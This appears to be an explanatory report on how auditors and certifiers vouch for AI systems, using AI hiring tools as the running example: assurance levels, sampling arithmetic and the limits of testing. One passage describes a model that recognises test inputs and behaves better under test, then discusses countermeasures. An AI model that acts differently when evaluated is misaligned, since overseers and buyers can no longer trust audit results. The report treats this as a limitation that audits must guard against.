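# Independent attestation and certification of AI systems: what each can establish against a standard

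## What attestation and certification mean

Attestation and certification are the two main ways an outside body can vouch for an AI system. In an attestation, an independent practitioner, usually from an accounting firm or a specialist audit firm, examines the system or the organisation behind it and reports a conclusion. In a certification, a certification body decides that a product, process or organisation meets a list of requirements and issues a certificate valid for a set period. Both practices are much older than AI. Accountants developed attestation for company accounts, and certification developed around manufactured goods.

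An employer buying software to rank job applicants wants to know whether the tool was properly built and is properly maintained. It can rarely find out for itself, because it has no access to the seller's code, training data or change records. In *Independent Assurance Reports* (2025), New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) gives public agencies a similar reason for relying on outside reports about their computing suppliers, which is that customers often cannot carry out the inspection themselves. The bureau adds that the risk still stays with the agency.

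Sellers usually answer with a document, and some have both kinds. Eightfold AI, an American company, sells software that scores candidates against vacancies. In May 2023 BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, reported on Eightfold's matching model in *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023). Eightfold AI (2025) later announced a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Greenhouse (2026), another hiring platform, has also announced one.

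### The parties to an assurance engagement

Accountants call the work behind an attestation an assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules for this work in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which does not cover audits or reviews of past financial information. Under that standard, a practitioner gathers evidence to express a conclusion that is meant to give other people more confidence in a piece of information.

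The standard distinguishes five roles. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. The measurer or evaluator measures it against the criteria. The engaging party hires the practitioner and agrees the terms. The practitioner collects evidence and gives the conclusion. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to read and act on the report. One organisation can hold several of these roles. A seller is often the responsible party, the measurer and the engaging party at once, and it may also be an intended user, though not the only one. But the practitioner can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user.

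In the Eightfold audit, Eightfold was the responsible party and, judging by the report's opening letter, also the client. BABL AI was the practitioner, and TruEra, an AI-testing company, ran the bias tests. The report's cover names a group of Eightfold's clients as the readers.

The IAASB also distinguishes the "underlying subject matter", which is the phenomenon being measured, from the "subject matter information", which is the result of measuring it. Here, the phenomenon is how the model scores men, women and members of different ethnic groups, and the result is a set of tables. Criteria are the benchmarks used for the measurement, and the practitioner must judge them suitable before accepting the work.

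BABL AI wrote its criteria around New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The central figure is the impact ratio. For each group the tester works out a scoring rate, meaning the share of the group's applications that score above the median, and divides it by the rate of the highest-scoring group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{scoring rate of the group}}{\text{highest scoring rate of any group}}$$

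Across about 16.2 million applications, the scoring rate was 0.514 for men and 0.508 for women, a ratio of 0.987. Among groups defined by both sex and ethnicity, white women had the lowest ratio, at 0.830. The criteria required Eightfold to justify any ratio below 0.8.

Evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. BABL AI's staff read documents, interviewed employees, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the test data. They then gave a positive opinion, the form used for reasonable assurance, which is the higher of two levels. The opinion was that "the bias testing and results" met the criteria in all material respects, so it covers only the tests and the figures Eightfold presented. BABL AI expressly excluded from its scope any certification that the model is "bias-free", and nobody measured the model's effect by age, disability or seven other characteristics.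 An employer therefore cannot take the "PASS" on the summary page to mean that the tool is fair.

Conclusions can also be unfavourable, so the fact that a seller has a report says little until someone reads the opinion. A practitioner who finds a material problem of limited reach gives a qualified conclusion, which accepts the information "except for" that problem. If the problem is pervasive, the conclusion is adverse. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence may have to disclaim any conclusion. KPMG's *What is an ISAE attestation report?* includes a small survey of Swiss organisations in which 2 of 27 said their reports on controls were qualified, and it cites a British benchmark of 20 percent.

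BABL AI noted that no generally accepted standards existed for auditing algorithms, and it followed ISAE 3000's guidelines on reports "where applicable". The IAASB lets practitioners claim compliance only if they have met all the relevant requirements, and it warns that loose phrases such as "by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead. BABL AI did not claim full compliance. Its report is structured like an ISAE 3000 report, but readers have to judge it by the procedures it lists.

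American practitioners work under the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Shea Brown, the lead auditor who signed the Eightfold opinion, calls them "substantively equivalent" to ISAE 3000 in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). American terminology puts more emphasis on the word "assertion", which CAMICO's *Definitions of terms relevant to attestation engagements* defines as any declaration about whether the subject matter accords with the criteria. The practitioner checks the seller's assertion.

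### Attestation engagements and direct engagements

In an attestation engagement, as the IAASB defines it, someone other than the practitioner does the measuring, and the practitioner concludes whether the result is free from material misstatement. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that the familiar example is the audit of annual accounts, in which management prepares the figures and the auditor gives a conclusion on them.

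In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring too, and presents the outcome in or alongside the report. If BABL AI had run the bias tests itself, the Eightfold audit would have been a direct engagement. The IAASB states explicitly that a company cannot change this by signing a statement of responsibility for the results afterwards.

In a direct engagement, the practitioner is independent of the seller but is not an independent check on the figures, because the practitioner produced them. In an attestation engagement, two parties have looked at the figures, but the seller initially chose what to measure and how. The practical step for the employer is to find out who ran the tests, which a good report states. BABL AI's report names TruEra as the tester and dates the last testing to about 6 March 2023.

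### How a certificate comes about

Certification belongs to a different tradition, called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines its vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard and confirmed it in 2025, so the definitions are current.

Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", whether in detail or in general terms. Almost anything can be assessed, including a product, process, service, design, person or organisation. Assessors first select material and then evaluate it by testing, inspection or audit. For information security certificates, GCSB describes an audit of the organisation's documents and a later audit of whether its activities match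 both the documents and the standard.

The next step is review, which ISO/IEC defines as "consideration of the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of the work so far, and of its results, with regard to the requirements. The decision that follows is a conclusion, "based on the results of review", that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated". If the decision is favourable, the body can proceed to attestation, which ISO/IEC defines as issuing a statement, based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated".

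Certification is "third-party attestation related to an object of conformity assessment", except for accreditation. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in it as a user. A seller's own statement is a first-party attestation, or "declaration". A consultant who carries out internal audits under the seller's control still counts as a first party.

Surveillance follows certification. It is a "systematic iteration of conformity assessment activities" that serves "as a basis for maintaining the validity of the statement of conformity". The issuing body can suspend the certificate, temporarily restricting it, or withdraw it. Accountants have no equivalent step. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must respond to facts that emerge after the report is dated and might have changed it, but has no duty to look for them after that date.

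Accreditation, the layer above, is "third-party attestation related to a conformity assessment body", and it conveys "formal demonstration of its competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific conformity assessment activities. An accreditation body vouches for the certifier, not for the hiring tool. ISO/IEC allows its authority to come from a government, contracts or market acceptance. On 1 January 2026, a single international body replaced the two associations that had headed this structure, one for certification and one for laboratories, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The new body's task is to manage the arrangements for mutual recognition across borders, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, from the American accreditation body ANAB.

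The definition of certification does not require the certifier to be accredited, so a careful buyer checks a certificate for the names of both the certifier and the accreditor.

### One word, several meanings

"Attestation" has several meanings. ISO/IEC uses it for the issuing of a statement of conformity and treats certification as one kind of attestation. The IAASB contrasts attestation engagements with direct engagements, a distinction that does not involve certificates. GCSB uses "attestation reviews" for reviews that follow the standards of professional accounting bodies, and "direct or non-attestation reviews" for those by IT consultants and others who may not follow those standards. In everyday business, the word means the auditor's report as opposed to a certificate, which is how KPMG explains it to customers.

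Sellers use these terms loosely. In one press release, Workday (2025), which makes personnel and finance software, described an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a report on its alignment with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide. It called both documents "accreditations" and then "certifications", and also called the report an "independent attestation". In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, only a conformity assessment body can hold an accreditation, and Workday was not presenting itself as one. The mistake was probably innocent, but a reader who took "accreditations" literally would think Workday had a status that belongs to certifiers.

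From here on, attestation is used in its business sense, to mean a report in which an independent practitioner states a conclusion about a subject measured against stated criteria. The practitioner or another party may do the measuring. Certification means a certification body's decision that an object meets stated requirements. The body issues a certificate of that decision, valid for a set period.

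### The two documents side by side

Many attestation reports cover controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. These reports come in two types. A Type 1 report gives a conclusion on whether the controls are suitably designed at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, which is at least three months in KPMG's practice and at least six in GCSB's guidance. The table shows the usual form of each document, based mainly on material from IAASB, ISO/IEC and GCSB.

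| | Attestation report | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An independent practitioner, often an accounting firm | A certification body, usually an accredited one |
| What it states | A conclusion, with the criteria and a summary of the work | That a named object meets named requirements |
| Period covered | A past date or a past period | A set term running forward from the decision |
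| How exceptions appear | In the text, as a qualified or adverse conclusion or a disclaimer | Seldom: an unfavourable decision means no certificate |
| Who may read it | Often only specified users, or readers under a confidentiality agreement | Usually anyone |
| How it lapses | No expiry date of its own; it goes out of date as the system changes | It expires, or the issuer suspends or withdraws it |

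Some real cases differ from the table. Workday links to both its certificate and its NIST attestation from a public web page. New York's law requires employers to publish a summary of the bias audit on their websites. The audit report has no expiry date, but the law bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

KPMG, which sells attestations, says the market regards them as stronger evidence than certificates of how well controls work, because auditors have to test more than certifiers typically do. This is plausible for a Type 2 report, which draws on months of evidence, but much less so for a Type 1. GCSB calls Type 1 reports "of limited use" and describes the American version as a check of one item per control. A buyer may well learn more from a certificate based on a full audit of an organisation's activities than from such a report.

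Neither a statement of conformity nor an attestation report is a warranty. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. According to the IAASB, whether a practitioner owes a legal duty to a buyer who reads an attestation report depends on the circumstances and the jurisdiction, so the buyer cannot infer such a duty just because the report is unrestricted.

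### What exactly was examined

What the examiner looked at matters more to the employer than the form of the document, and it is likely to be one of three things. The first is an organisation's processes, including who is accountable for AI, how the company assesses risk and what records it keeps. The second is the development and maintenance of one system, including where its training data came from, how its makers tested it and how they approve changes. The third is the system's behaviour when it processes applications.

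Good results on one of these do not carry over to another. Brown uses the employer's own example to argue that a company can have excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs, which an audit of the management system will not catch. Conversely, good bias figures for one version of a model are no evidence about the next version if nobody controls the changes.

Brown would therefore use certification for the organisation and professional assurance for technical claims about a system. He runs an audit firm, so he has an interest in that division, and the definitions do not require it. ISO/IEC's list of objects includes products as well as organisations. The IAASB's examples of subject matter range from the design of controls to "the fitness for purpose of a software package". Workday lists its NIST attestation as applying to "Workday, Inc.", the whole company,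 which Brown would leave to certification.

The employer asked how Eightfold's model was built and what happens when Eightfold changes it. Neither of Eightfold's two documents is mainly about this. The certificate covers how the company manages AI. The bias audit mostly covers the model's behaviour, measured on applications from 2021 and 2022, although BABL AI also checked that Eightfold had someone accountable for bias risks and had assessed those risks.

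Scope can also exclude the product a customer is buying. Workday's compliance page lists its HiredScore AI for Recruiting tool under both its SOC 2 report (an American attestation on security and related controls) and its information-security certificate. The list of products under its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not include HiredScore. An employer considering the tool would need to ask Workday whether the AI certificate covers it.

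## What reasonable assurance means and how an auditor reaches it

An attestation report can name the right product and still be based on very little checking, so practitioners have to tell readers whether they obtained reasonable or limited assurance. Both levels depend on engagement risk, the IAASB's term for the risk of giving a clean report on something that is seriously wrong.

An imaginary company sells a hiring model to 100 customers. It retrains each customer's copy once a month, or 1,200 retrainings a year. It requires a second data scientist to review every retraining before release. The company states that it followed this rule throughout 2025 and hires an auditor to examine the statement.

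### Reasonable, limited and no assurance

To give reasonable assurance, the auditor has to reduce engagement risk to "an acceptably low level in the circumstances of the engagement" and then give a positive opinion. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, similarly defines reasonable assurance in *AS 1000* as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". EU law requires reasonable assurance in audits of the largest online platforms.

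For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. The IAASB requires the work to be likely to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and the assurance can range from that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore represent very different amounts of work, so the IAASB expects auditors to describe their procedures in more detail than they would for reasonable assurance, and requires them to warn that the assurance is "substantially lower".

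American attestation standards call the two services an examination and a review. Both are based on ISAE 3000 (Revised), according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022) points out that an examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, and argues that readers may therefore be less likely to misunderstand it than a review. The center represents audit firms, which have an interest in selling the larger engagement, but the wording of the two conclusions supports its argument.

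| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| American name | Examination | Review |
| Engagement risk | Acceptably low | Acceptable, but higher |
| Typical work | Assessing risks, testing controls, inspecting records | Mainly asking questions and comparing figures |
| International wording, adapted to the hiring model | "In our opinion, the company complied, in all material respects, with its retraining rule." | "Based on our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company broke its retraining rule in any material respect." |
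| Question behind the American conclusion | Does the subject matter accord with the criteria, in all material respects? | Does the subject matter need any material modification to accord with the criteria? |

The value of the conclusion "nothing has come to our attention" depends on how hard the auditor looked. In a review of the hiring company, the auditor might ask the head of data science how the reviews work and compare monthly counts of reviews and releases. If the totals match, the auditor may never open a review record. But if something suggests a material problem, the IAASB requires the auditor to investigate further until they can tell whether it is real.

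The AICPA proposed a revision of the American standards in early 2026. A review would still focus on questions and comparisons, but the revision would confirm that questions alone are not enough, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). The proposed effective date is 15 June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* (2026).

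Auditors also sell a service that gives no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor agree in advance on what the auditor will do, and the auditor reports the facts. The report might state that the auditor inspected 20 retraining records and found a reviewer's signature on 19 of them. Readers have to decide for themselves whether 20 was enough and whether a signature proves anything, which the auditor would decide in an assurance engagement. A seller could describe either document as an auditor's report, so a buyer should check that it contains a conclusion.

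### Why assurance is never absolute

The IAASB accepts that reducing engagement risk to zero is "very rarely attainable or cost beneficial". Auditors usually test a sample, and two competent auditors may disagree about which evidence to collect and how far to trust it. Most of the evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. For example, a reviewer may have signed a retraining review without opening the file. Controls can also fail because people misunderstand instructions or work around a rule when a deadline is close.

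People also hide things from auditors. The PCAOB's *AS 1001*, an older standard, gives "the characteristics of fraud" as one reason an auditor cannot obtain absolute assurance. For example, an engineer who backdates a review leaves a record that looks much like a real one.

Checking every retraining would remove only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If the logs are digital, a short program can match all 1,200 releases to entries in the review file, but someone still has to read the reviews to find out whether the reviewers examined the releases. Even then, the auditor may read a document and miss the error in it. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, calls this nonsampling risk, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

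### Accepting the work and setting materiality

The auditor first decides whether to accept the job. The auditor must be independent and competent, and must expect to get the evidence. The criteria must be suitable and available to readers, so in this case customers must be able to read the retraining rule. If the company refuses to open its release logs, and the auditor believes that no conclusion would be possible without them, the IAASB forbids the auditor to accept the job as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it. If nothing prevents acceptance, the auditor and the company put the terms in writing.

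Next the auditor sets materiality, which is how large or serious a problem would have to be to affect the customers' decisions. The auditor uses it to plan the tests and to judge the results. The IAASB tells auditors to consider the needs of readers as a group, and to assume that they know the subject reasonably well and read with care. The auditor looks at numbers, such as the share of retrainings that skipped review, but also at how many people a failure affects, whether it breaks the law and whether someone did it on purpose. One retraining that a manager knowingly released without review could matter more than several released without review because of a misunderstanding.

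The auditor needs a tolerable rate for the count, which is the highest exception rate at which they would still rely on the control. The PCAOB suggests that 5 percent or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample alone, and 10 percent or more when other tests contribute. This guidance is for audits of company accounts, but the arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no check.

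The hiring company's auditor settles on a materiality level of 5 percent, or 60 unreviewed retrainings a year, which some customers would find far too many. They may never learn the figure, because the IAASB allows auditors to disclose their materiality levels in a longer report but does not require it.

### The audit risk model

The auditor then works out where the company's information is most likely to be wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides the risk into parts. Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before anyone applies controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it as well. Auditors often combine them in a simple formula:

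$$\text{audit risk} = \text{inherent risk} \times \text{control risk} \times \text{detection risk}$$

The formula suits reported figures better than it suits the retraining rule. As the IAASB notes, control risk is a less useful idea when the auditor is examining a control in the first place. So suppose that the hiring company also publishes a table of scoring rates by sex and ethnicity. The auditor puts inherent risk at 80 percent, because staff assemble the table by hand from 100 customers' data. Control risk is 50 percent, because the company's checks would catch about half of the serious errors. The chance that a material error reaches the auditor is therefore 40 percent. With a target of 5 percent for audit risk:

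$$\text{detection risk} = \frac{0.05}{0.80 \times 0.50} = 0.125$$

The auditor can accept missing one serious error in eight, or 12.5 percent. If the auditor finds that nobody performs the company's checks, control risk rises to 100 percent and the acceptable miss rate falls to 6.25 percent. The auditor then has to recalculate more of the table or find better evidence.

The 5 percent is the chance that the table is wrong and the auditor misses it, not the chance that a clean report is wrong. If auditors who never reject a correct table do 100 such audits, the table is correct in 60, wrong and caught in 35, and wrong and missed in 5. They issue 65 clean reports, of which 5, or nearly 8 percent, are wrong.

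All these inputs are estimates. The PCAOB describes its own version, which has an extra term, as "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors". In practice, it shows how much more work the auditor must do when the company's controls are poor.

Neither the IAASB nor the PCAOB fixes a percentage for "reasonable", so a reader cannot translate "reasonable assurance" into "the auditor is 95 percent sure". The IAASB states that the level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification", and the PCAOB's definition in AS 1000 contains no number. The familiar 5 percent comes from illustrations, such as a footnote in the PCAOB's sampling standard, which suggests that an auditor who prefers to quantify risk might accept a 5 to 10 percent risk of relying too much on a control.

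### Testing the control

The auditor first checks the design of the retraining rule, which means asking whether the review would stop a bad retraining if it were carried out as the company describes. To find out, the auditor follows one retraining from start to release. The auditor may find that the reviewer sees only the model's overall accuracy and not its scoring rates by group, that the engineer who trained the model can approve it, or that the release software accepts a version with no approval. If the design is this weak, there is little point in testing further, because the review would not protect anyone even if it were done every time.

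To test operation, the auditor checks whether the reviews took place all year. The IAASB generally treats evidence as more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly, when it comes from outside the company and when it is in writing. A log that the release system writes automatically is better evidence than a manager's recollection, provided that staff cannot edit the log.

The auditor also has to sample from the right list, which here is the whole year's release log. A sample from the file of completed reviews could never include an unreviewed release, because every item in that file has a review. The PCAOB likewise warns that an auditor of company accounts cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The auditor draws releases at random from the log, then finds and reads the review for each. If a review record is missing, the auditor ordinarily counts an exception.

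To work out how many releases to draw, let *p* be the true share of releases that had no proper review. The chance that one randomly chosen release did have one is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* releases in a sample did is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely, with a chance of 5 percent at most, if the true rate is as high as 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

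So the auditor needs to sample 59 releases. If all 59 had a proper review, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the exception rate is under 5 percent. That confidence describes the reliability of the sampling method. If the true rate were 5 percent or more, fewer than one sample in 20 would contain no exceptions. The PCAOB's own example uses a sample of 60. The total number of releases hardly affects the calculation, so a company with 12,000 releases would need almost the same sample as this one with 1,200.

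### Weighing exceptions

Now suppose that one of the 59 releases had no review. The upper limit becomes the value of *p* at which a sample would contain no more than one exception only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^{59} + 59p(1-p)^{58} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.078$$

The auditor can now conclude only that the exception rate is under about 8 percent, and the tolerable rate is lower than that. In the PCAOB's example, finding no exceptions in 60 items may justify relying on the control, but finding two or more may not. If there is only one, the auditor must use judgement.

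One response is to look at more releases. A single exception in a sample of 93 brings the limit back to just under 5 percent. But if the auditor adds 34 releases only after finding an exception, the company gets a second chance to pass, and the risk of passing a control whose true exception rate is 5 percent rises from just under 5 percent to about 7.5 percent. That risk is still within the PCAOB's suggested range, but the auditor should plan for it from the start.

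Small samples can also make a good control look ineffective. If the true exception rate is 1 percent, well within tolerance, about 45 percent of samples of 59 will contain at least one exception.

The cause of an exception therefore matters as well as the count. A reviewer checking the wrong version by mistake is a different problem from a manager switching off the approval step to meet a deadline. If the auditor finds that someone broke the rule on purpose, the PCAOB ordinarily expects the auditor to look more widely for other problems. A skipped review means that nobody was in a position to stop a bad model from being released, but it does not prove that one was.

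Before concluding, the auditor asks the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant information it knows of. The IAASB requires the auditor to consider all relevant evidence, including anything that contradicts the company's statement, and to add up the uncorrected errors, since several small ones can be material together.

### The forms of conclusion

If the company complied in all material respects, the auditor gives an unmodified conclusion, often called a clean one. The table sorts the other conclusions by what went wrong and how widespread the problem is.

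| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is wrong | Qualified conclusion ("except for") | Adverse conclusion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion ("except for") | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond specific aspects of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the rest. If the hiring company reviewed every retraining except those for one large customer, the auditor might conclude that it complied "except for" that customer. If it skipped most reviews for half the year, the conclusion would be adverse. If the release log for one month is missing, a qualified conclusion may be enough, but if the whole year's log is gone, the auditor disclaims a conclusion or withdraws. A disclaimer means that the auditor cannot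 tell whether the company followed the rule.

A company can also describe its own failure accurately. Suppose it broke its rule by reviewing only 70 percent of its retrainings, and its statement gives that figure. The IAASB then normally requires a qualified or adverse conclusion on the company's compliance. But if the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on the statement, the auditor can give an unqualified one and draw attention to the failure in a separate paragraph. A customer who reads only the conclusion might miss the failure.

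### Type 1 and Type 2 reports

If the hiring company asks for a Type 1 report on the design of its review rule at 31 December 2025, the auditor might finish after following a single retraining. For a Type 2 report on the whole of 2025, the auditor also draws the sample of 59 releases and reads their reviews.

An auditor can give reasonable assurance in either a Type 1 or a Type 2 report. The type depends on what the auditor examined, and the level of assurance depends on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepted. A seller who advertises "reasonable assurance" may therefore be offering a Type 1 report, which gives a well-supported opinion on how controls are designed but no opinion on whether they work in practice.

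Even a Type 2 report gives no assurance beyond the period it covers. According to the IAASB, the practitioner gives no conclusion about whether a process will keep working the same way. A customer who reads the hiring company's report in June 2026 therefore has no assurance about any retraining since the period ended in late December.

### Testing the model's behaviour

A complete set of reviews is only indirect evidence of how the model treats applicants. For direct evidence, an auditor could give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. Each pair is a trial, which the model fails if the two scores differ by more than a set margin.

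A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds low, but in the 16.2 million applications of the Eightfold audit it would mean about 1,600 failures. To rule out a rate that high, the auditor uses the same formula as for the retraining reviews:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}956$$

To claim with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For a small failure rate *p*, the number of trials needed is about 3 divided by *p*, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly *p*. If the model fails once, the auditor needs about 47,400 trials in total to support the same claim.

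Software can compare two scores without error, but checking other kinds of behaviour takes judgement, such as deciding whether a written summary of an applicant is misleading. If the checker misses one failure in ten, the number of trials needed rises to about 33,300. If the checker misses every failure of a certain kind, the result provides no evidence about failures of that kind.

Thirty thousand trials are practical when a computer runs them. It is harder to justify the formula's assumptions that each trial has the same chance of failure as a real application and that the trials are independent of one another.

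### Where the inference fails for AI

The hiring company retrains its models every month. Each retraining can change how the model treats names, so a clean result in January is not evidence about the February version unless someone can show that nothing relevant changed. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list other changes that have the same effect: adjustments to the model, changes in the surrounding software and shifts in how people use it. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion about the most capable AI systems may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

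Test inputs may also differ from real ones. Suppose that 1 percent of real applications come from people returning to work after a long break, and that the test set contains none. If the model fails on one in 20 of them, its overall failure rate is at least 5 in 10,000, five times the limit the auditor claimed to have ruled out. More trials from the same test set would not reveal this. A large enough random sample of real applications would, but privacy concerns may make one hard to get, and next year's applicants may differ.

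A model may also behave differently under test. Someone at the company may have programmed it to recognise test applications, or it may have learned cues in training that distinguish them from real ones. The *p* in the formula is then the failure rate under test, and the rate in real use could be anything. This resembles concealment in an ordinary audit, except that there may be no dishonest employee to find. Repeating the tests does not help, because a model that passes when it recognises a test will keep passing.

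The last assumption, independence, often fails because of how testers produce large test sets. Suppose the auditor writes 300 applications and makes 100 pairs from each by changing the names. If the model treats all the pairs from one application alike, the 30,000 trials contain only 300 independent results. The formula then rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent, a limit a hundred times weaker than the claimed 1 in 10,000. In practice the dependence is usually partial, so the auditor has to estimate where the true limit lies between these two.

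The sample of retraining reviews does not have this weakness, because the auditor picked releases at random from the complete log. Unreviewed releases may well cluster, for example in a week when the reviewer was on holiday, but the calculation still holds. It would fail if the auditor had taken all 59 releases from one convenient week.

### What an auditor can still offer

The auditor can limit the claim to what was tested. The report can name the version of the model, the dates of the tests and the source of the applications, so that readers do not apply the result to a later version. Brundage and colleagues, who also propose a scale of assurance levels for audits of the most capable systems, want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. In the hiring example, the result of the name test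 would lapse when the model is next retrained.

The auditor can then test again. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast. A full test after every monthly retraining would take about 360,000 trials a year for one customer's copy of the hiring model, and 36 million for all 100 customers. To reduce the number of trials, a company might accept a weaker claim. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials per retraining, or 3.6 million a year for all the copies.

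Retesting deals with a changed model but not with unrealistic inputs or a model that recognises tests. To address those problems, the auditor can mix test pairs into the stream of real applications, or rescore past real applications with only the name changed. Either method might still fail if the model detects a difference that the auditor has overlooked. The IAASB's rules require the auditor's report to describe significant limits on measuring the subject where appropriate, so the report can disclose this risk.

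The auditor can also confine the conclusion to controls. American practitioners did this when they examined defence contractors' answers to a questionnaire on business ethics. According to the PCAOB's *AT Section 9101*, they aimed to establish that the contractor had the policies and programmes it described and that these operated during the period. The practitioners gave no assurance that these measures made employees follow the code of conduct, or that anyone had obeyed procurement law.

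An auditor of the hiring company can similarly conclude that the company reviewed its retrainings in 2025, without giving an opinion on the model's scores. That conclusion does not depend on how the model behaves under test, and later retrainings do not make it false. It is only as useful to a customer as the reviews were, so the customer needs to know what the reviewers checked and what they did when a model failed.

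## Examining how one AI system is built and maintained: the German audit standard and the NIST framework

An auditor can confirm that the hiring company reviewed its retrainings in 2025 without telling a customer whether the reviews were any good. In a review, a second data scientist might compare the scores of eight groups of applicants, or might only glance at one accuracy figure and sign. Which of these counts as a review depends on the criteria. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, asks in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, "What's the definition against which we're testing things?"

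German auditors can use IDW PS 861, a standard for audits of AI systems. American auditors can start from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST wrote for organisations managing their own risks, but neither document gives auditors a complete checklist.

### What makes criteria suitable

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor may accept an engagement only if the criteria have five characteristics. The table gives the IAASB's definition of each characteristic and an invented example of a criterion for the hiring model that lacks it.

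| Characteristic | Meaning | A criterion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The result helps the intended users make decisions | "The model scores an application in under two seconds" |
| Complete | The result leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | "The company compares scores by sex", with nothing on ethnicity |
| Reliable | Different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "The company tests for bias regularly" |
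| Neutral | The result is free from bias | "The company tests the ten customers it considers most typical" |
| Understandable | The intended users can understand the result | "The fairness index exceeds 3", with no explanation of the index |

How much weight each characteristic deserves is a matter of professional judgement, but the IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. ICAEW points out that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so an auditor cannot avoid this requirement by offering less assurance.

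The IAASB calls criteria "established" if a law prescribes them or a recognised body of experts issues them after a transparent process. The auditor may presume that established criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise, although those from an expert body must also be relevant to what the users need to know. The presumption does not cover criteria that someone writes for a single engagement. The IAASB considers it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that such criteria are suitable, but when the seller is the engaging party, its acknowledgement gives a buyer little reassurance.

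Even a well-known standard may be too general to use for assurance on its own. ICAEW gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, which it says must first be converted into control objectives specific to the organisation. ICAEW also proposes a test for laws and regulations that works equally well for AI frameworks. A text is too vague if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both be "properly prepared" under it. Management then has to write down its interpretation, and the auditor's opinion refers to both the text and the interpretation.

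Sometimes suitable criteria exist for only part of the subject. The hiring company's auditor may find suitable criteria for approving a release, but none for deciding whether the model ranks the right people first. The IAASB lets the auditor report on the first part alone, though the auditor may need to state in the report that it does not cover the rest. An auditor who discovers after accepting the work that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing. An auditor who continues can no longer give a clean conclusion.

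### A standard for AI systems: IDW PS 861

The Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), the institute of German public auditors, published a draft of its AI audit standard, PS 861, for comment in 2022 and completed it in March 2023. When the final version appeared, Betriebs-Berater (2023), a German business law journal, noted that AI systems are typically one-offs, shaped by how people build, train and use them. WPK (2026), the German chamber of public auditors, lists PS 861 as the current standard for voluntary audits of AI systems outside the audit of annual accounts. It also lists IDW questions and answers from June 2025 on using PS 861 to check the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

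The IDW draft defined AI narrowly. It excluded classical statistics and programmed routines, according to Jakoby, a German auditor who summarised it. The draft would not have covered a hiring tool that added up points under fixed rules, even if the tool rejected as many people as a trained model.

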